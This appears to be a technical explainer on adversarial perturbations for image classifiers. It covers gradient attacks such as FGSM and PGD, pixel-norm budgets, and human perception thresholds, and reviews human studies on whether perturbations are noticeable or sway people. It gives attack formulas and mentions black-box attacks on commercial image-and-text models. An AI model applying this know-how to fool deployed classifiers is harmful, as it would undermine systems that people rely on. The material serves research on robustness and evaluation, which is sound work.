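# Perceptual quality of adversarial perturbations: pixel-level and feature-level constraints

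## What adversarial perturbations are and what "imperceptible" means

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image that makes a classifier assign it to the wrong category. The altered image is an adversarial example if people still see the original category in it. Research on the subject grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they could change the label a neural network gave a correctly labelled photograph by slightly shifting its pixel values. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, recall that a person typically could not tell the two pictures apart. Many papers have since called such perturbations imperceptible, but the word covers several claims, and a perturbation can be imperceptible in one sense and obvious in another.

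### From pixels to an attack

A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the intensity of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why a limit of eight levels appears in papers as 8/255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 values.

The classifier takes the array and returns a probability for each category. Current classifiers are nearly always neural networks, which compute their answers in layers. A convolutional network, for instance, slides small filters over the image, then more filters over the results, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Each intermediate value is called a feature, or activation. An attack can limit how much it changes these values, just as it can limit how much it changes the pixels.

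A loss function turns the network's answer into a single measure of error. The usual one is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 at 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image holds one number per pixel value, which tells how steeply the loss rises as that value increases. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring the loss down. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up, within a limit:

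$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the original image, y is its label, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the maximum allowed size of the perturbation. The double bars denote a pixel norm, which measures the perturbation's size as a single number. The most common norm, L∞, is the largest change to any pixel value.

Nobody has an efficient way to find the exact maximum in general, so attacks settle for an approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient once, raises every pixel value with a positive gradient by the full ε, and lowers every value with a negative gradient by the same amount:

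$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

If the loss were linear in the pixel values, shifting every value by the full L∞ budget, in whichever direction increases the loss, would raise it most. Each shift is tiny, but a 224×224 RGB image has 150,528 values, and the effects of the shifts add up.

The loss is curved, however, so one long step can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM, also known as iterative FGSM) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It clips any pixel value that moves more than ε from the original back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget, and after each step it moves the image to the nearest one that the budget allows. Under an L∞ limit, this projection is the same as clipping. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness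 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use 10 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255 to make altered images for training. A classifier trained on such images is called a robust model because small perturbations fool it less easily.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a particular wrong label. To make a model label a cat as a dog, a targeted attack lowers the loss for "dog" instead of raising the loss for "cat", but the steps are otherwise the same. The attack success rate is the share of attempted images that the model misclassifies as the attack intends.

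### Why the altered image has to stay close

Without a limit on the perturbation, the attack problem is trivial. An attacker could paste a photograph of a dog over a photograph of a cat, which would sharply increase the loss for "cat", but the classifier would be right to answer "dog". An attack exposes an error only if the original image's label y still fits the altered image. People can't check every image in a large benchmark, so researchers use a small perturbation budget instead, assuming that an image very close to a cat picture is also a cat picture.

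Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, compares two definitions of an adversarial example. Under the usual one, x′ is adversarial if its distance from x is below ε and the model misclassifies it. The broader one, which he prefers, replaces the distance limit with the requirement that x′ and x have the same true label. It therefore includes visible changes such as rotation and blur. It also makes explicit that the distance limit was meant to keep the true label unchanged, but applying it requires someone to supply the true label of x′.

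A perturbation that stays within the budget can still change what people see in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. In a small human study, they found that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of the altered images. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people either. A benchmark that keeps the original labels counts such cases as errors by the model.

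A model's label for an image can also stay the same after the image's content is lost. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual constraint by requiring the change to be at least a certain size while the model keeps its original, correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept every label with near-total confidence as the images turned into coloured noise. A second network, not used in the attack, correctly classified only 48.5% of them at the largest distance. A pilot study with five people also suggested that the content had been lost.

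### Attackers who do not need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues accept that small perturbations are interesting but dispute that they have much to do with security. They sort attackers by what each has to preserve:

- An attacker limited to indistinguishable perturbations receives an image at random and must return one that nobody can tell from it.
- A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter must preserve the content, but paying viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border.
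- Someone on a banned list who walks past a face-recognition camera and a guard can wear any disguise that does not arouse suspicion.
- A spammer can build an image from scratch so long as it carries the advertisement.
- A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything at all.

For the first attacker, they looked for a real product or service worth attacking and found no compelling case. The usual example at the time was a stop sign with subtle markings that mislead a self-driving car. They replied that knocking the sign over is easier, works in any light and requires no machine learning. Borji (2022) adds that no person watches the input to a system that checks millions of faces, so a visible change does not disadvantage the attacker.

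Robustness to small changes may not carry over to the larger ones that such attackers would use. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading robust model for handwritten digits, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. When they changed only the background pixels, leaving the digit readable, the model misclassified every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six tries.

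Their case rests on a 2018 search that found nothing and on scenarios that they themselves call sketches. They also grant that stealth can help an attacker, since an unnoticed attack is easier to deny and keeps working for longer. This supports a narrower conclusion than "imperceptibility does not matter". Requiring the altered image to stay close to the original is useful in a benchmark that must reuse the original labels without asking people, and in basic research on how networks and human vision differ. It also makes sense for an attacker whose images must get past a human reviewer. However, that reviewer rarely has the original to compare, so the image needs to look unremarkable, which is a different and often easier requirement than matching its source.

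### Four requirements behind one word

Papers that call a perturbation imperceptible may mean that people give the altered image the same label as the original, that they cannot tell the two apart side by side, that they do not suspect any alteration when they see the altered image alone, or that the change does not sway their judgement. The table below considers four edits to a photograph of a vase in front of a cream wall. Its entries are guesses at how a typical viewer would respond, except for the last row, which draws on experiments described later.

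| Edit | Same label | Indistinguishable side by side | No suspicion when seen alone | No sway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick black line across the picture | yes | no | no | yes |
| Wall recoloured from cream to pale green | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Vase replaced by a jug, with no visible seams | no | no | yes | no |
| Every pixel value moved by at most 2 levels, towards "cat" | yes | nearly | yes | no |

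Conversely, a perturbed image can be indistinguishable from its original and still look tampered with. Suppose the original photograph has a harsh flash and an odd colour cast. If an attacker raises one pixel value in a corner by a single level, nobody will be able to tell the copy from the original, but people who see either picture alone may well think that someone has altered it.

The strictest standard for "imperceptible" is that observers cannot tell the perturbed image from the original, but this standard has no fixed threshold. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it depends on how long observers have to look and how motivated they are to find a difference, so a claim that observers cannot see a change means little without the viewing conditions.

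### Whether perturbations sway people

The fourth requirement seems to follow from the second, since what people cannot see should not influence them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) use a looser definition of an adversarial example. They argue that the definition cannot require imperceptibility, because an image that changes a person's classification has changed what the person perceives, so no adversarial example could exist for humans.

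"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" attacked ten convolutional networks at once and relied on the perturbations transferring to human viewers, because no gradient was available for the brain. The researchers put a layer in front of each network that blurs the outer parts of an image roughly as the eye does. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is visible on a screen, but the researchers judged it too small to change the class for a viewer with time to look.

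Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast masks, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to label it as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Some pictures were clean, and others carried either a perturbation towards the opposite class or the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down version is just as large and has nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the predictions of two held-out test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

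Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on those with the upside-down noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, estimates the average rise in errors over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A further test checked whether perturbed pictures are merely harder to read. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 levels, and could answer only "cat" or "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups of images.

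Borji objects that the effects are small, that visible perturbations make them less surprising, and that the study lacks controls for distortions such as blur. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly suggest that the large perturbations in the 2018 data may just cover up the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. Fifty people who did the cat-and-dog task with no time limit still made more errors on the perturbed images, 13.5% against 8.9%.

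Their next three experiments therefore did without both the brief exposure and the large budget. Between 389 and 396 people in each experiment looked online at two altered versions of one photograph, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The pairs differed by experiment:

- In the first, one version of a cat photograph raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it.
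- In the second, a photograph of something else carried a perturbation towards "cat" in one version and the mirror image of that perturbation in the other.
- In the third, the two perturbations pointed to two different classes, such as cat and truck. Participants saw the same kind of pair under both questions, "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?", so a habit of choosing the sharper or the more distorted picture could not explain the result.

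Across perturbation budgets, people's choices were biased in the same direction as the networks', by 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. At a budget of only 2 levels, participants in the cat-or-truck design chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a neural network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

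A shift of two percentage points would be undetectable in any single person, and it appears only when people must choose between near-identical pictures. When asked to classify one image, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. But 2 levels is a quarter of the 8/255 that robustness tests on CIFAR-10 commonly allow. A small pixel budget is far better at preserving the label than at preventing influence on people, and a claim that it prevents influence has to be tested.

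It is unsettled how similarly humans and machines see adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image. But their stimuli included television static and collages of features, for which educated guesses often succeed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images, the answer options and the algorithm that generated the images. Robust models also cannot replace human observers. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested 17 robust classifiers on images designed to make pairs of other models disagree. The classifiers matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average,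 while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

### A definition with a tolerance

Attacks that recolour a wall or alter a texture need a definition that does without a pixel norm. Researchers call them unrestricted attacks. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, offer a formal definition as part of a framework for studies with human raters. It starts from an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gets right. A transformation with no pixel-norm limit turns x into x′. With h(x) standing for the label that people most often give to x, their definition counts x′ as an unrestricted adversarial example if three conditions hold:

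1. The label people most often choose stays the same: $h(x') = h(x)$.
2. The model disagrees with it: $f(x') \neq h(x')$.
3. Ratings of how modified the images look differ on average by no more than a tolerance Δ: $|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]| \le \Delta$, with x drawn from the source images.

The rating R_H runs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2. The opening assumption rules out what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an image the model already misclassifies.

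The third condition compares the altered images with their source rather than with an ideal of photorealism, which the originals themselves would not meet. In one of the SCOOTER experiments, untouched photographs received an average rating of only 0.921, more than a full point short of "definitely real". They came from ImageNet, which contains old pictures with low resolution, uneven lighting and artefacts that a present-day viewer may find suspicious. To meet this condition in that experiment, an attack's images would have to average between 0.721 and 1.121, so an attack that made its pictures look markedly more real than the originals would also fail. The same comparison works for cartoons or virtual-reality scenes, where photorealism doesn't apply. The margin of 0.2 is based on how far ratings of unaltered photographs varied in simulated groups of participants, so it reflects differences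 that can arise without an attack.

Because the definition uses averages, an attack can pass even if some of its images are crude. With originals at 0.921, everyone could rate about 7% of the attack's images −2, provided the rest matched their originals. The definition also covers only two of the four requirements. Raters see images one at a time and may never see the original of an altered picture, so the conditions test only the label and the absence of suspicion. The vase in front of its newly green wall can pass, even though anyone comparing the two photographs would notice the change at once.

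## Why perturbed images look wrong to people

People notice some changes to an image far more easily than others of the same size in pixel values. For example, noise that is invisible in a hedge can stand out in the sky above it. Vision scientists have measured these differences for decades, but standard gradient attacks don't account for them.

### The just noticeable difference

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change of a given kind that an average observer detects. Each kind of change, such as making a patch brighter, making it redder or adding fine stripes to it, has its own threshold.

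The usual test pattern is a grating, a set of soft-edged light and dark stripes. In the simplest experiment, which *Edge-Aware Image Color Appearance and Difference Modeling* (2023) describes, people adjust the contrast of a grating until they can only just see it. For brightness patterns, contrast usually means Michelson contrast:

$$C = \frac{L_{max} - L_{min}}{L_{max} + L_{min}}$$

L is luminance, the amount of light that reaches the viewer from a point on the screen, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold contrast, so a threshold of 2% means a sensitivity of 50.

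Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) used a stricter method in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*. They showed about 20 people a faint grating in one of four positions on a screen and asked which position it was in. Viewers could look for as long as they liked. The threshold was the contrast at which they chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

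People therefore detect some patterns below the threshold and miss some above it. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted a model, *castleCSF*, to 18 sets of such measurements and estimated the expected variation between observers at a factor of roughly 1.5. Many people will therefore still see a change slightly below the average threshold.

### Coarse and fine detail

Sensitivity depends on the pattern's spatial frequency, or how closely the stripes are packed. Researchers measure this in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field. One degree is about the width of a little fingernail at arm's length.

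Wuerger and colleagues found that people are most sensitive to brightness patterns at 1 to 2 cycles per degree, where they could reliably detect a contrast of 2% to 3% on backgrounds of 20 to 200 cd/m². *Beauty and the beholder* gives the usual peak as about 4 cycles per degree, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. The test patterns probably explain part of the difference. Wuerger and colleagues made the patch smaller as the stripes became finer, and small patterns are harder to see. At 2 to 6 cycles per degree, quadrupling a patch's area lowered the contrast needed to detect it by between a third and a half.

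Sensitivity falls on both sides of the peak. At high frequencies, the eye's optics blur the stripes together before they reach the retina. Ashraf and colleagues explain that sensitivity falls at low frequencies because neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress one another's responses (lateral inhibition), which weakens the response to gradual changes.

### Masking

Those thresholds come from tests with gratings on a plain background. Leaves, gravel and fur already contain strong contrast, so a weak pattern on top of them is hard to pick out, an effect vision scientists call masking. Edges also mask small changes close to them, while a clear sky or a painted wall masks almost nothing.

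*Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) compares two copies of one picture with the same amount of noise, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 27 levels. The picture looks grainy when the noise is spread evenly, but the researchers consider the noise unnoticeable when it follows the picture's structure. This is their own judgement of a single example.

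Engineers who compress images and video use masking to decide where they can afford errors. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, borrow one of their models for an attack. It estimates a just noticeable difference for each pixel of a greyscale image:

$$J = T + A - 0.3 \cdot \min(T, A)$$

T is texture masking, which is large where filters find strong local variation. A is luminance adaptation, which depends on the average brightness around the pixel. Its value is about 3 levels just above mid-grey, 6 at white and 17 at black. The last term accounts for the overlap between the two effects.

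On a smooth mid-grey wall, T is zero and the threshold is 3 levels. Suppose foliage of the same average brightness has a T of 12. Its threshold is then 12 + 3 − 0.9, or about 14 levels. A change of 8 levels would be well above the threshold on the wall and well below it in the leaves.

### Brightness and colour

The visual system combines the signals from the eye's colour receptors into a brightness channel and two colour channels, red-green and yellow-violet. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), a model that predicts visible differences between images, relies on the finding that both colour channels are much less sensitive to the patterns in complex images. Wuerger and colleagues found that colour sensitivity is highest for coarse patterns and declines as the detail gets finer, so a broad tint across a wall is easier to see than the same tint in tiny dots. For this reason, JPEG and most video formats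 commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness.

It is less clear how quickly red-green detail disappears. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a screen along rails to find the finest high-contrast patterns that 18 observers could see. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. Since one cycle takes two pixels, these limits correspond to about 47, 45 and 27 cycles per degree. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk conclude that halving the colour resolution is justified only for yellow-violet.

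An earlier estimate, which the castleCSF paper cites, puts the limit of isolated red-green vision at about 12 cycles per degree. The 2025 experiment did not match the brightness of red and green for each observer, so some people may have seen a faint brightness pattern in the stripes. Attacks do not match brightness either, so the experiment's higher limit is the safer guide for judging a perturbation.

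### Why gradient attacks leave visible noise

The sign step in FGSM discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel value in the sky that barely affects the loss changes by the full budget, just like one on the edge of a cat's ear. The only exceptions are values whose gradient is exactly zero and values too close to 0 or 255 to change that much.

An L∞ limit does not discourage an attack from changing smooth areas such as the sky. It restricts only the largest change, so an attack can alter one more pixel by up to the same amount without exceeding the limit, and doing so may raise the loss a little. After the repeated steps of BIM and PGD, some pixel changes are only partway to the limit, but many are at or near it.

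Wang and colleagues blame visible artefacts on this limit, which is the same for every pixel and applies to each one independently. They note that the problem is less obvious when an attacker has full access to the model, because a very small budget is then enough. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot compute the model's gradient, but can attack a substitute model and hope the perturbation also fools the target. This generally takes a larger budget.

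Perturbed images also look wrong because the gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, with little relation to the objects in the picture. Each pixel value feeds into thousands of calculations, and its gradient is the sum of their effects on the loss, some positive and some negative. Neighboring pixels are multiplied by different filter weights, so their gradients can easily have opposite signs. Ordinary training optimizes for correct answers on photographs and does little to smooth out these differences. The gradients of robust models tend to follow the outlines of objects more closely.

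The sign step turns the noisy gradient into dense grain. Random grain contains patterns at many spatial frequencies, including those people see best, and a clear sky has no texture to mask them.

The attack also changes the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately, which produces coloured speckle. A grey pixel stays grey only if all three values move in the same direction. If the directions were independent, they would match in two of the eight possible combinations, and three quarters of the grey pixels would take on a tint.

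Much of the colour in that speckle may be too fine to see, but the speckle also changes brightness. Green supplies about 72% of the luminance of white on a standard screen, red 21% and blue 7%. If the green value of a mid-grey pixel rises by 8 levels while red and blue fall by 8, the pixel becomes greener and about 6.5% brighter.

### A grey patch at 128 and 136

Suppose an attack raises a flat grey patch from 128 to 136 in all three channels, a change of 8/255. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, luminance is proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2:

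$$\left(\frac{136}{128}\right)^{2.2} \approx 1.143$$

The patch becomes about 14% brighter, which is a Michelson contrast of about 6.7% (0.143 / 2.143). That is two to three times the threshold of 2% to 3% that Wuerger and colleagues measured under the most favourable conditions. The background is also within the range they tested, since a pixel value of 128 gives about 44 cd/m² on a screen whose white reaches 200.

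Thresholds for gratings can reasonably be compared with those for a sharp-edged patch, because Ashraf and colleagues' *castleCSF* predicts the visibility of plain discs from the peak of the sensitivity curve for gratings. The two kinds of threshold also agree, since a contrast of 2% to 3% corresponds to a step of about 2.3 to 3.5 levels from 128, close to the 3 levels in the compression model. A step of 2 levels has a contrast of 1.7%, just below the measured range.

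The patch is visible because the two greys meet at its edge. If the whole picture were a uniform grey of 136, a viewer without the original would have nothing to compare it with.

### Viewing distance and screen

A sign step usually raises some pixels and lowers their neighbours, so the grey patch would contain values of 120 and 136. The contrast between them is about 14%, twice that of the uniform change, but the pattern is much finer. Whether people see it depends on how large each image pixel appears. The table gives approximate figures for a 24-inch Full HD monitor.

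| Image size on screen | Viewing distance | Image pixels per degree | Finest pattern, in cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 120 cm | 76 | 38 |
| Original size | 60 cm | 38 | 19 |
| Enlarged 4 times | 60 cm | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Enlarged 10 times | 60 cm | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The last two rows are close to the peak of human sensitivity. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide, so people normally enlarge it to see what it shows, which also makes the perturbation easier to see.

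At a greater distance, the eye blurs neighbouring pixels together. If each pixel in a 4-by-4 block moves up or down by 8 levels at random, the block's average typically moves by only 8/√16, or 2 levels, which is below the threshold of 3. If every pixel rises by 8, the average also rises by 8. Stepping back therefore hides random grain well before it hides a uniform change of the same size.

Reflected light reduces contrast because it adds the same luminance to light and dark areas. On the 200 cd/m² screen, the original patch and the raised one have luminances of about 44 and 50 cd/m². If daylight on the glass adds 50 cd/m² to both, the Michelson contrast between them drops from 6.7% to 3.2%, close to the threshold. A perturbation that people miss on a phone outdoors may be obvious on a monitor in a dim office.

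### Common faults and their causes

The type of fault often indicates its cause better than the total size of the perturbation does. *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks* (Quan, 2020) shows two altered pictures of a squirrel. One has a discoloured neck, even though its average squared change is little more than a third of the other's. The usual causes are listed below, but an image can have several faults at once.

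- **Grain in flat regions:** the attack gave sky and walls the same budget as textured areas.
- **Colour cast:** the colour channels shifted by different average amounts over a wide area.
- **Checkerboard or grid:** filters that move several pixels at a time cover some pixels more often than others, which leaves a repeating pattern in the gradient.
- **Over-smoothed texture:** a filter or smoothness penalty removed the picture's own fine detail along with the noise.
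- **Damaged lettering:** the attack warped or redrew strokes only a few pixels wide, and readers know what letters should look like.
- **Ghost of another picture:** the attack started from an image of the target class and stopped before it had removed all traces of it.

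## Limiting the change with a pixel norm

Whether people notice a change depends on where it falls, how fine its pattern is and what colour it has. A pixel norm doesn't measure any of these, so an invisible change and an obvious one can have the same norm.

### Four norms

Let δᵢ be the change to one pixel value and n the number of values in the image. For any p of at least 1, the norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

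A larger p gives more weight to the biggest individual changes. Papers on adversarial examples mostly use four versions:

- L0 is the number of values that change at all. Some papers count pixels instead, so a pixel counts once even if its red, green and blue values all change. L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
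- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L∞ is the largest single change. The formula approaches it as p grows.

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that the first experiments on adversarial examples used L2. Goodfellow reports in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that most work had since settled on L∞.

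### Staying within the budget

For L∞, projecting a perturbation back into the budget means clipping each change, as BIM and PGD do. For L2, projection rescales the whole perturbation:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

Rescaling shrinks all the pixel changes by the same factor, while clipping reduces only those that exceed the limit. The table shows the effect of each method on three pixel values that have changed by 12, −3 and 5 levels.

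| Norm | Size of (12, −3, 5) | Budget | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 1 | (12, 0, 0) |
| L1 | 20 | 8 | (7.5, 0, 0.5) |
| L2 | 13.3 | 8 | (7.2, −1.8, 3.0) |
| L∞ | 12 | 8 | (8, −3, 5) |

For L0, the attack keeps the largest changes and undoes the rest. For L1, it shrinks every change by the same amount, here 4.5 levels, and undoes any change smaller than that.

The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 255. Clipping to this range never increases a norm, because it only moves the new values back towards the originals. Saving the image, however, rounds every value to a whole level. This can push an L2 perturbation slightly over its limit, and it deletes any change of less than half a level. Anyone who measures robustness should therefore test the saved file rather than the array in memory.

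The choice of norm also affects the attack's steps. FGSM's sign step suits an L∞ budget. Under L2, the best step on a linear loss is proportional to the gradient, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) prefers L2 partly for this reason. An L2 step barely changes a sky pixel that has little effect on the loss, but it can change a few influential pixels a great deal.

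Some attacks have no fixed budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) describes the alternative, which is to treat the norm as a penalty. The best-known example, the attack by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

The function f is positive while the model still gives the correct label and drops to zero once the label is wrong. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to perturbation size. The attack tries several values of c and keeps the smallest successful perturbation, so it produces a distance for each image rather than a success rate at one limit on perturbation size.

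PGD's random start can add visible noise. At a budget of 8/255, it usually shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8 levels before the first gradient step, which gives noise with a root-mean-square size of about 4.6 levels. Later steps push many of the values to the limit anyway. But where the gradient keeps changing sign, the steps largely cancel out, and the initial noise can remain without doing much to fool the model. Random starts are useful in robustness tests because trying several makes the attack more likely to find a perturbation that fools the model. An attacker who needs a clean-looking image can start from the original, as BIM does.

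### Where 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 come from

The original argument for L∞ concerned digital precision. An 8-bit image stores only whole intensity levels, so a camera cannot record a change much smaller than one level, and a classifier should not respond to such a change. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" and points out that the perceived size of a change also depends on how many pixels it affects. A budget of 8/255 is sixteen times the half-level change that rounding can remove, so the precision argument does not support the budgets in use today.

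Those budgets are conventions. A 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS) set limits between 4/255 and 16/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The 16/255 limit remains common in black-box attacks. For example, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it on photographs from the 2017 competition to attack commercial models that take both images and text.

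Few authors give a perceptual reason for using a pixel norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used one. Half of those 27 used it because other papers had. Another 20% assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

An L2 budget is hard to interpret without the image size. RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 models at an L2 budget of 0.5, on the 0-to-1 scale. If an attack spreads this evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 2.3 levels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget changes each value by only a third of a level, and rounding to whole levels would remove the change.

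### The same L2 norm in two very different pictures

On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attack that moves every value by 8 levels makes a perturbation with an L2 norm of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

on the 0-to-1 scale. Turning a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white changes 147 values by 1 each. Its L2 norm is √147, or about 12.1. One edit covers the picture with faint grain, and the other puts a white square on a black background.

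Many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) as a measure of image quality. It compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change per value:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a smaller change. Halving the change to every pixel adds about 6 dB. Both edits have a PSNR of about 30 dB. Their values must match because, for images of a given size, PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale. Citing PSNR in a paper that already limits the L2 norm therefore adds no independent evidence of visual quality.

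An L∞ budget also guarantees a minimum PSNR. PSNR is lowest when every pixel value changes by the full budget. This minimum is about 36 dB for a budget of 4/255, 30 dB for 8/255 and 24 dB for 16/255.

A third edit shows the opposite problem. It starts with a picture whose left half is black and whose right half is white, and moves the boundary sideways by one pixel.

| Edit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ | PSNR |
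|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8 levels | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.03 | 30.1 dB |
| 7-by-7 black square turned white | 147 | 147 | 12.1 | 1 | 30.1 dB |
| Black-white boundary moved by one pixel | 672 | 672 | 25.9 | 1 | 23.5 dB |

The moved boundary is probably the hardest of the three edits to notice, yet its L2 norm is more than twice that of either other edit and its L∞ norm is 32 times that of the grain. The white square is the smallest change under L0 and L1.

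Norms also don't depend on how the changes are arranged. Raising every value by 8 levels makes the picture slightly brighter, while raising a random half of them by 8 and lowering the rest by 8 makes it grainy. Both edits have the same PSNR and the same value under each of the four norms.

### Close images that look different, distant images that look alike

Goodfellow gives an example from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. It contains a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3, the L∞ budget often used for this dataset, gives an L2 distance of 8.4. The noisy copy is still a 7, but it is much further from the original in L2 than the 9 is. The 9 is also closer in L0 and L1. In L∞ the noisy 7 is closer, because the original 7 and the 9 differ by almost the full range in at least one pixel. Goodfellow adds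 that uniform noise is an especially unfavourable case for the other norms, and that L0 and L1 can do better in other cases.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images that are close in a norm always look alike to people. They altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by less than the L0, L2 and L∞ budgets that earlier papers had used. In online studies, participants frequently put the original and the altered image in different categories. Earlier work had already shown that images can look alike without being close in a norm, so closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar.

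This result matters for robustness tests that reuse the original labels, and it is consistent with the later human study by Bartoldson and colleagues. But both studies used tiny images and tested only whether the category had changed. Sen and colleagues point out that people notice small changes in a normal-sized picture long before they would call the object something else.

### Measuring the mismatch

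Sen and colleagues therefore measured just noticeable differences. They used three ImageNet photographs that often appear in adversarial research, a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels. For each photograph they defined ten directions, which are fixed patterns of change that can be made stronger or weaker. Two were the perturbations that FGSM and PGD computed against Inception V3, a convolutional network. The researchers designed the other eight by hand. These altered between one and all 268,203 of the pixel values, in the red channel or in all three, with the changes in a central rectangle, at scattered points or around the animal's eyes.

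Participants started with the original picture and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time. They submitted the picture when it first looked different, and could go back to the original to compare. If they saw no difference at 128 levels in one of the hand-made directions, they could give up.

The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They checked participants' attention with four extra trials, in which a picture stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. They excluded anyone who responded before step 18 or after step 22 in any of these trials, which left 42 people.

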